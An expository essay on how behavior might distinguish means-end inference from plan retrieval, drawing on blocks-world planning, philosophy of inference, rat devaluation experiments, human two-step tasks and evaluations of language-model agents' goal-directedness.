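# How behavior might tell means-end inference from plan retrieval

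## The two explanations and what a behavioral test must do

An agent (a person, an animal or a program) that reaches its goal by a sensible series of steps may have worked the steps out or remembered them. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have all tried to tell which from behavior, but this is hard even in simple cases. Suppose a hotel guest walks into a dark room, pushes her key card into a slot by the door and presses the light switch. She may have done the same in another hotel last month. Or she may never have seen such a slot before, but have read on the notice beside it that the room has no power without a card. Someone watching from the corridor would see the same two movements either way.

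The guest who reasons from the notice uses means-end inference. She works out which actions would achieve her goal from information about what actions do and require. The guest who goes by last month's hotel uses plan retrieval. She produces a stored plan, or a blend of stored plans, because the present situation resembles earlier ones. Both terms describe how a plan came about on one occasion, not how good it is. Retrieval is often quicker, and an agent may well have originally inferred the plan it now retrieves.

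### A stacking task, worked through

AI researchers have an exact notation for what actions do and require. A state *s* is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and a goal is also a set of facts. An action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which are the facts that must hold before the agent can carry it out. Its effects are add(*a*), the facts it makes true, and del(*a*), the facts it makes false. The action is possible in *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the new state (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one that satisfies the goal. A planner is an algorithm that finds such a sequence.

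In an example with three blocks, C sits on A, while A and B sit on the table. The only action is to move one block, and it has two preconditions: nothing may sit on the block being moved or on the block it is moved onto. The table always has room. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

Moving A first is impossible, because C sits on it. The agent could put B on C straight away, which achieves half the goal but leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three. It could also move C to the table and then put A on B. That achieves the other half, but now B has a block on top and cannot go onto C. The plan that works is this:

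1. Move C to the table. Nothing sits on C, so the move is legal, and it frees A.
2. Move B onto C. Both blocks are free.
3. Move A onto B. Both blocks are free, and both goal facts now hold.

An agent searches when it compares such sequences and their results before it touches a block. To do this, it uses an action model, which is information about what each action requires and changes. A policy instead maps each situation directly to an action, so the agent compares no possible futures when it chooses. Three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements, so a policy for this one goal could be a list of the arrangements with a move for each. Other policies use cached values, which are stored estimates of how good an action or situation is. The agent learned these estimates earlier and does not recompute them.

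Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, describe much the same contrast in animals and people. A habit system picks actions by values built up over a long history of reward. A goal-directed system represents how actions lead to outcomes, which some researchers picture as a branching tree of decisions.

### Four sources of the same three moves

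The simplest source is a stored plan. The agent has built this tower before from this starting position, and it repeats the moves. Almost any change to the task will expose such an agent.

A stored plan is much harder to recognize when the agent adapts it. Some adaptation is shallow, as when the blocks are now red, green and blue and the agent puts the new colors in the old places. But suppose a clamp now holds B to the table, and pressing a button releases the clamp. The agent recalls the three moves, finds that B does not move, and inserts a button press before step 2. It may have done so because it had encountered a similar clamp before, or because it noticed that a precondition had failed and looked for an action that would restore it. In the second case, the repair was a small piece of means-end inference inside a plan that came mostly from memory.

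The third source is a compact policy for one domain. A well-known policy for stacking tasks is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. It solves tasks the agent has never seen, with any number of blocks, and in the example above it produces the same plan as search. Corrêa and colleagues set tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, far beyond any list of remembered arrangements. They read the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, and found that it often used this strategy.

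The last ability is general inference over an action model. An agent with this ability can work out what to do from a description of actions it has never performed, whether they involve blocks, trucks or anything else.

Adapted plans and compact policies make the question hard. Both succeed on new tasks, so novelty alone does not distinguish them from general inference. They also cannot be neatly classed as inference or retrieval, because an agent would make the same moves whether it had just derived the unstack-and-rebuild rule from its action model or learned it from a thousand worked examples.

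### What philosophers require of inference

Philosophers have mostly asked what inference is, and only secondarily how to detect it. *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) starts with a person who recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. One belief can cause another without any inference. A habitual depressive's thought that he is having fun may regularly cause him to think that the world is full of suffering, but he hasn't inferred the second thought from the first. Boghossian therefore proposes the Taking Condition, which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. He writes about beliefs and expressly leaves practical reasoning aside. Applied to plans, the condition would require the agent to move C *because* it takes that move to help build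 the tower.

The condition is demanding, and it may lead to a regress. If taking is a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, that belief looks like one more premise, and something must in turn connect the enlarged set to the conclusion. Boghossian also worries about children, who seem to reason during hide-and-seek without any concept of a premise. In a later paper, he grades inferences by how much they involve and accepts that in quick cases like the wet streets there seems to be no separate state of taking.

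Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, tries to keep the condition that a creature must take its premises to support its conclusion, without requiring it to think about support. On this account, a creature can meet the condition through dispositions that keep its picture of the world accurate and coherent, together with feelings of being right or unsure. The paper's example of a failure to infer is useful to experimenters. On a day when Barcelona played Real Madrid, Sam concludes that Real Madrid lost from the true belief that Barcelona won. The premise is a good one, but Sam hates Real Madrid and would have drawn the same conclusion from almost any premise. Drawing the same conclusion regardless of the premises is a sign that no inference took place, and experimenters can observe it in behavior.

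Other accounts begin with action. Kever (2017), in *Do animals think rationally?*, reports the philosopher Cameron Buckner's argument that many animals make rational decisions without language. Buckner says some of them have "a subjective take on the suitability of the option" for their goal. One of his examples is lions in the Selous Game Reserve, which usually leave giraffes alone but reportedly learned that a giraffe in a sandy river bed can get stuck and trip. The case fits Buckner's view, but a few lucky kills and a good memory for river beds would also explain it. Buckner allows judgments of similarity to count as rational inference, provided they respond to the features that make an option suit the goal. His position therefore doesn't fit neatly into the division between inference and retrieval, because retrieval also depends on resemblance to earlier cases.

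Another account of instrumental reasoning in animals, closer to the planning notation, requires three elements, none of which depends on language. First, the agent brings about an intermediate state that has no value in itself, such as C being on the table. Second, it does this because it represents that state as making a difference to the goal. Third, it represents the connection as a fact about the world, independent of its own past actions, so it would act differently if it learned that the connection had changed.

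*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) goes further and rejects the sharp boundary in favor of a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inference in words. If that is right, a test can at best place an agent nearer one end for a given purpose. On any of these accounts, an experimenter can test whether the agent's choice depends on its goal and on the facts about what leads to what. If either is changed, the choice should change to match. Behavior may not be able to settle whether the agent also takes its premises to support its choice, in Boghossian's full sense. Boghossian argues that even a person's stated reasons are only evidence on this point, since saying afterwards that something was one's reason does not make it so.

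### Candidate marks

Six kinds of behavior recur in the literature as possible marks of means-end inference.

- Response to changed goals. From the same starting position, someone now wants C on B. One move suffices, and an agent that replays the old plan builds the wrong tower. For animals, the usual version is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes a reward unwanted after training and then checks whether the animal still works for it. Shea and colleagues call this a "litmus test" for goal-directed choice.
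- Response to changed preconditions. The clamp on B is an example. The goal and the blocks stay as they were, but one action now requires something it did not require before.
- Recombination of known actions. The agent learned to move blocks on one occasion and to press buttons on another, and now has to join the two for the first time.
- Transfer to new domains. Boghossian observes that inferential ability is general: whoever can draw the conclusion about wet streets can draw one of the same form about space-times, while knowing hardly anything about them. An agent that plans from an action model should likewise cope with trucks and parcels once it knows the rules. Renaming everything in a familiar task is a weaker version, because the structure stays familiar.
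- Rejection of failing means. A method that has always worked is at hand and looks right, but one fact about the present case defeats it.
- Processing cost. Working a plan out should take longer as the number of steps or alternatives grows, while the cost of recall should depend more on how familiar the task is.

Melis notes that comparative psychologists commonly treat success on the first trial as a sign of inference and gradual improvement as a sign of associative learning. First-trial success rules out learning during the test, but it doesn't show what the agent already knew. An agent with a large store of plans, or with the unstack-and-rebuild rule, can also succeed the first time.

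### When a result counts as evidence

A result favors one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if the agent infers, divided by its probability if the agent retrieves. The odds of inference over retrieval after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. An agent that infers might solve the original stacking task 95 percent of the time, and an agent that has practiced it 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for success is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so an observer who began at even odds would be about 51 percent sure that the agent inferred after seeing it succeed. If B is clamped to the table, the inferring agent might succeed 80 percent of the time and the agent that replays a stored plan only 10 percent.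 The ratio is then 8, and a success moves the observer from 50 to 89 percent.

That second figure is too generous because it assumes that replaying is the only kind of retrieval. Suppose the observer splits the retrieval half of the odds equally between two kinds of agent. One replays, and the other has many stored plans and ways of patching them, and would succeed 70 percent of the time.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of solving the clamp task | Probability after success |
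|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replay of a stored plan | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Stored plans with patching | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The test almost rules out replay, but it slightly strengthens the patching hypothesis. Reporting that an agent passed is therefore of little use without a list of the rival explanations under which it would have failed. In the extreme case, a table that stored a response for every possible input would pass any test of which responses an agent gives.

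Adding more tests helps only if they distinguish between explanations that haven't yet been ruled out. Ten further tasks on which inference and patching predict the same result have a combined ratio of 1. Povinelli and Henley (2020) raise a similar worry about chimpanzee research in a paper whose title begins *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*. "Never" seems too strong, because a new variant can be informative when its designer has a particular rival explanation in mind and knows where it should fail.

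### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. Psychologists distinguish competence, what an agent is able to do, from performance, what it does in a given test. An animal may ignore a problem because it is frightened or has just eaten. A person may misread the instructions, and a program may run out of time.

Classical planners, which search over an action model by design, show that a system can plan and still fail a task. Corrêa and colleagues gave three of them 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task. The strongest, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 of 360 tasks. It also searched on the other 126 but found no plan within those limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the same tasks, and on versions with scrambled names its reasoning sometimes reached a limit of 65,536 tokens, the units of text in which it works. A failure at that limit is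 weak evidence about whether the model can plan.

A failure is weaker evidence against inference when an inferring agent would often fail too, and the likelihood ratio reflects this. If an inferring agent solves the clamp task 80 percent of the time and a replaying agent 10 percent, the ratio for a failure is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, which is fair evidence against inference. Suppose the button is then moved to where the agent can barely reach it, so that an inferring agent succeeds only 30 percent of the time and a replaying agent still succeeds 10 percent. The ratio rises to 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and a failure is very weak evidence. Experimenters therefore add control tasks to check separately that the agent wants the goal, can perform each action and has noticed the relevant facts.

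An agent may also be able to infer but act without using that ability. The hotel guest who has stayed in fifty such rooms pushes in her card from habit, and watching her doesn't show whether she could work out what to do if the slot were broken.

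## Rats that stop working for food they no longer want

Spoiling a reward after training, which is called outcome devaluation, can help show whether an action is a habit like the hotel guest's. The experiment Adams and Dickinson published in 1981 had three steps.

1. Training. Hungry rats pressed a lever for food. They also received a second kind of food that came regardless of what they did.
2. Devaluation. Away from the lever, the experimenters gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. For the experimental group it was the food they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free food.
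3. Test. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe the second and third steps in more detail in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. The rats ate sucrose pellets and then fell ill from an injection of lithium chloride. After several pairings they ate fewer pellets, and in the test they pressed the lever less than the control rats did. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because the control rats had been ill too.

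The third step depends on withholding the food. If a rat presses only because the sight of the lever triggers pressing, or because it has a high cached value for pressing, nothing that happens away from the lever changes either of these. But if the test delivered pellets, this rat would also slow down, because every press would now bring something nasty. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as the others while the experimenters withheld it, but pressed less once pressing produced food again. When no food comes, a rat can slow down selectively only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now disgusting.

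These experiments are usually small. Balleine and colleagues used two groups of eight thirsty rats, which had to pull a chain and then press a lever (or the reverse) to get sucrose. In the one session with sucrose, the rats performed the first action between 5 and 6 times a minute and the second between 6 and 7 times. One group was injected with lithium immediately afterwards, and the other six hours later, too late to put the rats off sucrose. In the next day's test, the first group performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, some rats tasted the sucrose again after the illness, and those rats performed the first action less. It seems that a rat has to taste a food and find that it no longer likes it before its dislike affects the earlier steps towards that food. The step nearest the food is affected without this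 tasting, so a simpler process may control it.

### Belief and desire

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter standard for calling an animal's action intentional. *GOALIATH* (2021), a theory of goal-directed behavior, summarizes the standard as two criteria. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its behavior relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome. Experimenters test for desire by devaluing the outcome, and for belief by changing what the action causes.

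The usual method is contingency degradation. Contingency here means how much difference the action makes to the chance of the outcome:

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

Suppose an experimenter divides a session into ten-second periods, and the rat presses the lever in 100 of them and does not press it in another 100. During training, pellets arrive in 20 of the periods with a press and in none of the periods without one. The experimenter can then add free pellets, with or without cancelling the pellets that pressing used to earn.

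| Arrangement | P(pellet given press) | P(pellet given no press) | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Free pellets added | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Pellets only without a press | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

In the second arrangement, food follows pressing exactly as often as before, so a rat that only repeats actions that were followed by food has no reason to stop. Balleine reports in *Corticostriatal Intrusions* that goal-directed actions nevertheless decline when ΔP falls to zero, and decline faster when it turns negative. Actions that earn other outcomes do not decline, so the free food hasn't simply made the animal less willing to work.

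Approaching a bowl of food can fail the belief criterion for goal-directed action, even though it might look like an obvious case. Wayne Hershberger arranged for chicks to get food by moving away from the bowl, but they kept approaching it. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still got food about 30 percent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works.

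Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, reply with the record of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food. The bird pecked at the signal, but now each peck canceled the food. Eventually it stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had believed that pecking caused food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it brought the pecking back. More likely, whatever signals food attracts the bird. In ordinary surroundings, an animal drawn to food in this way behaves just like one that knows approaching will get it fed.

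Responses made close to the food can also pass a devaluation test. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, rats pushed less at the panel in front of the food tray after an aversion treatment, even if they had not tasted the food since. Sensitivity to an outcome's value therefore doesn't show means-end inference unless there is also evidence that the animal knows what its action does.

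A failed test can also mislead. Dickinson and a colleague found that making rats thirsty instead of hungry, which ought to change how much they want a sugar solution, affects their behavior only if they have already consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who had not given them that experience might see no change and conclude that their behavior was not goal-directed. Heyes and Dickinson use this case to argue that no single failed test can settle whether behavior is goal-directed.

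### Overtraining

Practice can make rats insensitive to devaluation. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes a 1982 study in which Adams let rats earn either 100 or 500 food rewards, one for every press, and then gave half of each group an aversion to the food. When pressing no longer produced food, the rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less if they had the aversion, but those that had earned 500 pressed at about the same rate whether they had it or not. When pressing produced food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less in both groups, so the treatment had also worked on the rats that had earned 500 rewards.

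Repetition alone doesn't seem to produce the change. Adams had other rats make as many presses as the 500-reward group for only 100 rewards. They stayed sensitive if their training took two days, but not if it was spread over ten. In another experiment, rats that got 100 rewards for pressing and hundreds more that didn't depend on pressing also became insensitive. The rule for giving rewards matters too. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that after brief training, rats rewarded by the number of presses remained sensitive, while rats rewarded for pressing after a certain time had passed did not.

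Overtrained rats can fail the test for belief as well. Dickinson and colleagues trained rats on two levers until they had earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each. The researchers then began delivering free sucrose, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less, while those with more training kept pressing both.

Some results conflict with this. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to make two responses for the same reward, gave one response far more training than the other, and found both equally sensitive to devaluation. This may be because their rats could make several responses and earn more than one reward. A rat that presses one lever almost constantly has few periods in which it doesn't press and gets nothing. Without those periods, it can't learn how likely the reward is when it doesn't press, which is the second probability in the formula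 for ΔP.

The evidence from people is mixed. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported that people's actions became habitual after extended training, but other attempts to produce habits this way have failed. Having alternatives may matter in people too. Klossek and colleagues (2011) taught young children two actions that produced different video clips, then showed them one clip until they tired of it. Children who had chosen between the two actions during training now preferred the action that produced the other clip. Children who had been offered only one action at a time used both equally, although the two groups had performed the actions equally often during training.

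Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, adapted the devaluation test for adults by using money. In their first experiment, 90 participants earned gold and silver coins over 200 trials. They then learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more of those coins would be worthless, but each choice still cost a cent. For the remaining test trials, the experimenters hid the results of every choice. Gillan and colleagues point out that people who keep responding for worthless coins may have a strong habit, weak goal-directed control, or both, and that the test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

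### What sensitivity rules out

A rat that passes both tests is not just replaying a fixed response to the lever or relying only on a cached value for pressing, but it may still not be planning. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) discuss accounts in which the thought of an outcome calls up the action that used to produce it. In a rat with such a link, the thought of pellets would prompt pressing only while the rat wanted them. The link might also weaken when pellets began to arrive without a press, in which case the rat would pass the contingency degradation test too, without ever having considered pressing and worked out the result.

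This is plan retrieval in which the goal is part of the cue. A person who asks herself "what did I do last time I wanted coffee?" would also stop going to the machine on a day when she wanted tea. An agent with cached predictions of where its actions lead could also adjust to a changed reward without search. In the terms of the stacking example, devaluation gives a high likelihood ratio for inference over replay, but a ratio close to 1 for inference over retrieval that starts from the goal.

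De Wit and Dickinson contrast these accounts with others in which the animal first considers a response and then its outcome. This is closer to means-end inference, but in the standard experiment the inference is very short. The rat has pressed the lever and received pellets many times, and it only has to add that it no longer wants them.

Devaluing a reward strongly enough can disrupt even actions that a cue triggers. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a signal for a reward prompts an action that has earned the same reward. Weak devaluation, such as letting participants eat their fill, left this tendency intact, while complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. One explanation they consider is that people take control of a habit when enough is at stake. A rat or person who stops after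 a drastic devaluation may therefore have been acting from habit until then.

### Choosing a stored sequence

Continuing to press for unwanted food is ambiguous too. A rat in a lever experiment presses, goes to the food tray, eats, and returns to the lever to press again. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, argue that with enough practice these movements join into units, which the rat then chooses and performs as a whole. One such unit could be "go to the tray, then press the lever", with the food arriving in the middle. If the rat stores a single value for the whole sequence, making the food disgusting elsewhere leaves that value unchanged. The rat may then keep pressing, as it would from habit, even though it chooses the sequence for its expected results.

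If so, the insensitivity should wear off. Running a ready-made sequence saves time, but time is worth little when no food is coming, so a rat should go back to choosing step by step. Dezfouli and colleagues gave 20 rats about 450 sucrose rewards each, made half of them averse to sucrose, and then tested all 20 for ten minutes with no sucrose. The two groups pressed about equally in the first five minutes (p = 0.91), but the rats with the aversion pressed significantly less in the last five (p = 0.016).

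The result fits the prediction, although Dezfouli and colleagues accept that the unfamiliar absence of food might have restored goal-directed control for some other reason. Either way, the result would be hard to explain if practice had erased what the rats knew about the lever and the food. A simple habit that faded for lack of reward should have faded at the same rate in both groups. The account also offers another explanation of why rats trained on two levers often stay sensitive to the food's value. These rats sometimes go from the tray to the left lever and sometimes to the right, so they have no fixed sequence to store.

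*Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) describes more direct evidence from an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions. The individual actions looked habitual in devaluation and contingency tests, but the rats cut back on the sequence that led to the devalued food. Dezfouli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 15 people 270 trials of a task with two choices per trial. After a reward, people who repeated their first choice tended to repeat the second as well, even when the first had led somewhere unexpected and a different second choice might have been better.

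Such an agent uses both processes. It retrieves ready-made sequences of steps from memory, but chooses between them based on what they lead to.

### Language-model agents

Researchers have begun to put related questions to language models that act in simulated worlds. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score compares its actual performance with two reference points:

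goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Towers of random blocks average 15 centimeters, the model should be able to average 17 given how well it measures, and its towers actually average 16. It would score 0.5, because it achieved half the improvement over random that its skill allows. The score measures how fully a model uses its ability, so a model that measures badly but does its best can still score 1.

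Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all since superseded, in March and April 2025. They ran each task 30 times for each of three numbers of blocks. In one task the models had to find the tallest pair of blocks, and in another they had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. A third added building the towers, with a 20 percent chance that a random action would replace the model's choice, and the fourth combined all these demands. Most models were not fully goal-directed. They often took too few measurements, although most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was their only task.

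The researchers also considered counting a model's measurements as a sign of persistence. They note that this can't distinguish deliberate from habitual behavior, because a model may get stuck repeating the same output. The main score has a similar limit, since a model that recalled how to compare blocks would do as well as one that worked it out.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested changes closer to those in the animal experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on grids that it could see in full. They used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with ten runs on each. The model chose a best move 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent on the largest. They then reflected the grids, rotated them, transposed them,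 or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance.

That is evidence against a memory for particular layouts or a preference for one direction. A compact policy for finding paths through grids is still possible, because the rules of movement stayed the same and it would work just as well on a rotated grid.

In the most revealing test, a locked door blocked the way, and the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Keys and doors are common in games, so the model could have recalled that plan. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. This resembles contingency degradation, because collecting the key now made no difference to reaching the goal. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When a grid had two equally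 short routes and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress that association when the key is useless. Like the chicks' approach to the bowl, its moves towards the key would look sensible in a task where keys open doors. But on the grid without a door, it left the key alone in 83 percent of runs, so a rule of always collecting keys can't explain its behavior either.

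## People replanning after rewards or routes change

A rat that stops pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants may be relying on a stored prediction of what pressing leads to. To detect an agent that relies on such predictions, an experimenter has to change the route to the reward.

### Three ways to choose a path

Suppose a walker eats breakfast in a park every morning. The west path leads over a bridge to the lake café, and the east path leads over another bridge to the hill café. She rates breakfast at the lake 10 and breakfast on the hill 4. She could choose her path in any of these ways:

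- Cached values. She remembers how good each path has turned out to be and takes the better one. She doesn't need to know which café it leads to.
- A cached map. For each place, she has stored which places tend to follow and how soon. She combines this with what each café is worth to her now. Peter Dayan introduced this kind of map in 1993 under the name "successor representation".
- An action model. She knows only single steps, such as that the west path leads to the west bridge, and she strings them together when she has to choose.

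Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, call the first method model-free and the last model-based. The cached map falls between them, and its arithmetic is short:

V = MR, where M = (I − γT)⁻¹

Here each entry of *T* is the probability that the agent, behaving as it usually does, goes directly from one place to another. *R* lists the reward at each place. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of *M* is the expected number of visits to one place after starting from another, with later visits discounted. *V* lists the resulting value of each place.

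The formula follows from adding up rewards step by step. As *Reward Bases* sets out, the value of a place is the reward there, plus the discounted reward one step later, and so on: V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … Factoring out *R* gives V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R, and the sum in brackets equals (I − γT)⁻¹.

With γ at 0.9, the row of *M* for the west path has 1 for the path itself, 0.9 for the west bridge, 0.81 for the lake café and 0 for everything else. Only the cafés carry a reward, so the west path is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The east path is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, and she goes west. (Some researchers leave the starting place out of *M*. This changes the formula slightly, but not her choice.)

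Now suppose the hill café hires a better cook. The walker tries the food at a friend's party and raises her rating of the café to 20. In a separate case, the ratings stay at 10 and 4, but the park reroutes the paths beyond the bridges so that each bridge leads to the other café. A friend drives her to each bridge and she walks on from there, so she sees where each bridge now leads without taking either path from its start.

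| Way of choosing | Hill café now worth 20 | Each bridge leads to the other café |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | West 8.1, east 3.24: goes west (wrong) | West 8.1, east 3.24: goes west (wrong) |
| Cached map | West 8.1, east 16.2: goes east (right) | West 8.1, east 3.24: goes west (wrong) |
| Action model | West 8.1, east 16.2: goes east (right) | West 3.24, east 8.1: goes east (right) |

The cached map fails in the second case because its row for the west path still points to the lake café. Walking on from the bridges updates the rows for the bridges, but the row for the path stays out of date until she takes the whole path again or goes over it in her head.

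*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the cached map as a compilation of the action model that discards the individual steps. An agent can learn the map without ever having an action model, by correcting its predictions a little after every move, much as it would learn cached values. Choosing with such a map is therefore closer to plan retrieval than to means-end inference. But a walker who uses one changes her path as soon as her goal changes, so a test that changes only the goal can't distinguish her from a walker who plans.

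### Changing rewards and routes for people

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people show the pattern in the middle row of the table. The design resembles the walk in the park and is also described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*. Participants first saw two sequences of three items, each followed by a different reward. They then saw each sequence again from its second item onwards, with one change. In the reward condition, the two rewards were swapped. In the route condition, the third items were swapped, and each kept its old reward. Finally, participants chose between the two first items, which they had not seen since the change.

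In both conditions, the other first item is now the better choice, so someone who plans from an up-to-date action model should do equally well in both. In two experiments, people adjusted better when the rewards had changed than when the route had. They still had some success in the route condition, which they would not have had if they had used only stored predictions. The results are consistent with people relying partly on stored predictions and partly on working out what to do.

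A planner who learns about routes more slowly than about rewards could produce the same gap. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which reports similar tests on 130 people at low risk from drinking, includes a simulation of such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. If the walker learned about routes at this rate, after one walk from each bridge she would still think it 70 percent likely that the west bridge led to the lake. She would go west because she was planning with an out-of-date action model. After a second walk from each bridge, she would think it 49 percent likely and would slightly prefer east.

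Another kind of change, called policy revaluation, can help separate these explanations. Suppose the west bridge also has a turning to a kiosk with terrible food, which the walker never takes. *M* reflects where she usually goes, so its row for the west path gives the kiosk a weight of zero. One day she starts from the bridge and finds that the kiosk has become the best place in the park. No route has changed, so even the planner who is slow to learn routes will now take the west path to the kiosk. With the cached map, the value of the west path won't rise until she has updated that row, however good the kiosk is.

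### The two-step task

These experiments depend on a few choices after a single change. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, instead used a task in which the rewards kept changing, so that every trial provided evidence. Each of 17 people completed 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two options, A and B. Option A led to state *a* 70 percent of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while B usually led to *b*. In either state, they then chose between two more options, each of which paid money with a probability that drifted slowly over the session.

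The most informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly lands in *b*, and wins. A model-free learner credits A with the win and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner concludes that *b* is better than she thought and that B is the usual way to get there. If both states were worth 0.5 before and *b* is now worth 0.6, the planner's values are:

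- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

She should therefore switch to B. The sign of planning is an interaction between reward and transition, in which a win makes people more likely to repeat their first choice after a common transition and less likely after a rare one.

Daw and colleagues found evidence of both strategies. Overall, people tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a win (p < 10⁻⁸), but the interaction was also significant (p < 0.00005) and was in the direction planning predicts for 10 of the 17 participants. In a model that combined the two strategies, the median weight was 61 percent on model-free values and 39 percent on planning. Researchers still use this interaction to measure model-based behavior, as in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol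 use disorder.

In the two-step task, drifting rewards change what states *a* and *b* are worth, but option A leads to *a* 70 percent of the time throughout. An agent could therefore store how likely each option is to lead to each state, multiply those probabilities by the latest rewards, and also produce the interaction between reward and transition type. The interaction is strong evidence that a person doesn't rely only on cached values for A and B, but weak evidence that they don't use stored predictions.

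The absence of any sign of planning in a person's choices is also hard to interpret. Someone who could plan would have little reason to, because planning brings almost no extra reward. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a planner and a model-free learner, each at its best settings, and found that the planner was rewarded on 55.7 percent of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8 percent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reached the same conclusion from its own simulations.

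### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues then simulated a version in which planning does increase reward. Common transitions occurred 80 percent of the time, and there was no second choice. One state gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner was rewarded on 64.9 percent of trials and the simple model-free learner on 59.4 percent.

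But the simple learner now showed the interaction too, although it ignored transitions. This was a side effect of the analysis. The learner tended to prefer its chosen option more strongly when that option was the correct one, and correct choices more often led to a win after a common transition or a loss after a rare one. The learner was therefore already more likely to repeat its choice after those trials, whatever it learned from them. When Akam and colleagues added a term to the analysis for whether the choice had been correct, the simple learner no longer showed the interaction.

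A richer habit can also produce the real signature of planning, and better statistics don't remove this problem. One of the simulated agents used the last trial as a cue. It learned four rules by ordinary model-free learning: after a win in *a*, choose A; after a win in *b*, choose B; after a loss in *a*, choose B; after a loss in *b*, choose A. If this agent chooses A, lands in *b* by a rare transition and wins, it follows its rule for a win in *b* and switches to B, as a planner would, but without considering where A or B leads.

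A careful experimenter can detect this agent because only the most recent trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's values also reflect earlier wins and losses. The second agent was much harder to detect. It keeps an estimate of which state is currently rich and follows a fixed rule of choosing A if that state is probably *a* and B if it is probably *b*. Starting from even odds, one win in *b* raises the probability that *b* is rich to 80 percent, and a second raises it to about 94 percent (ignoring the small chance that the states have swapped in between). This agent infers what situation it is in, but it retrieves the action for that situation. With its best settings, it won about as often as the planner.

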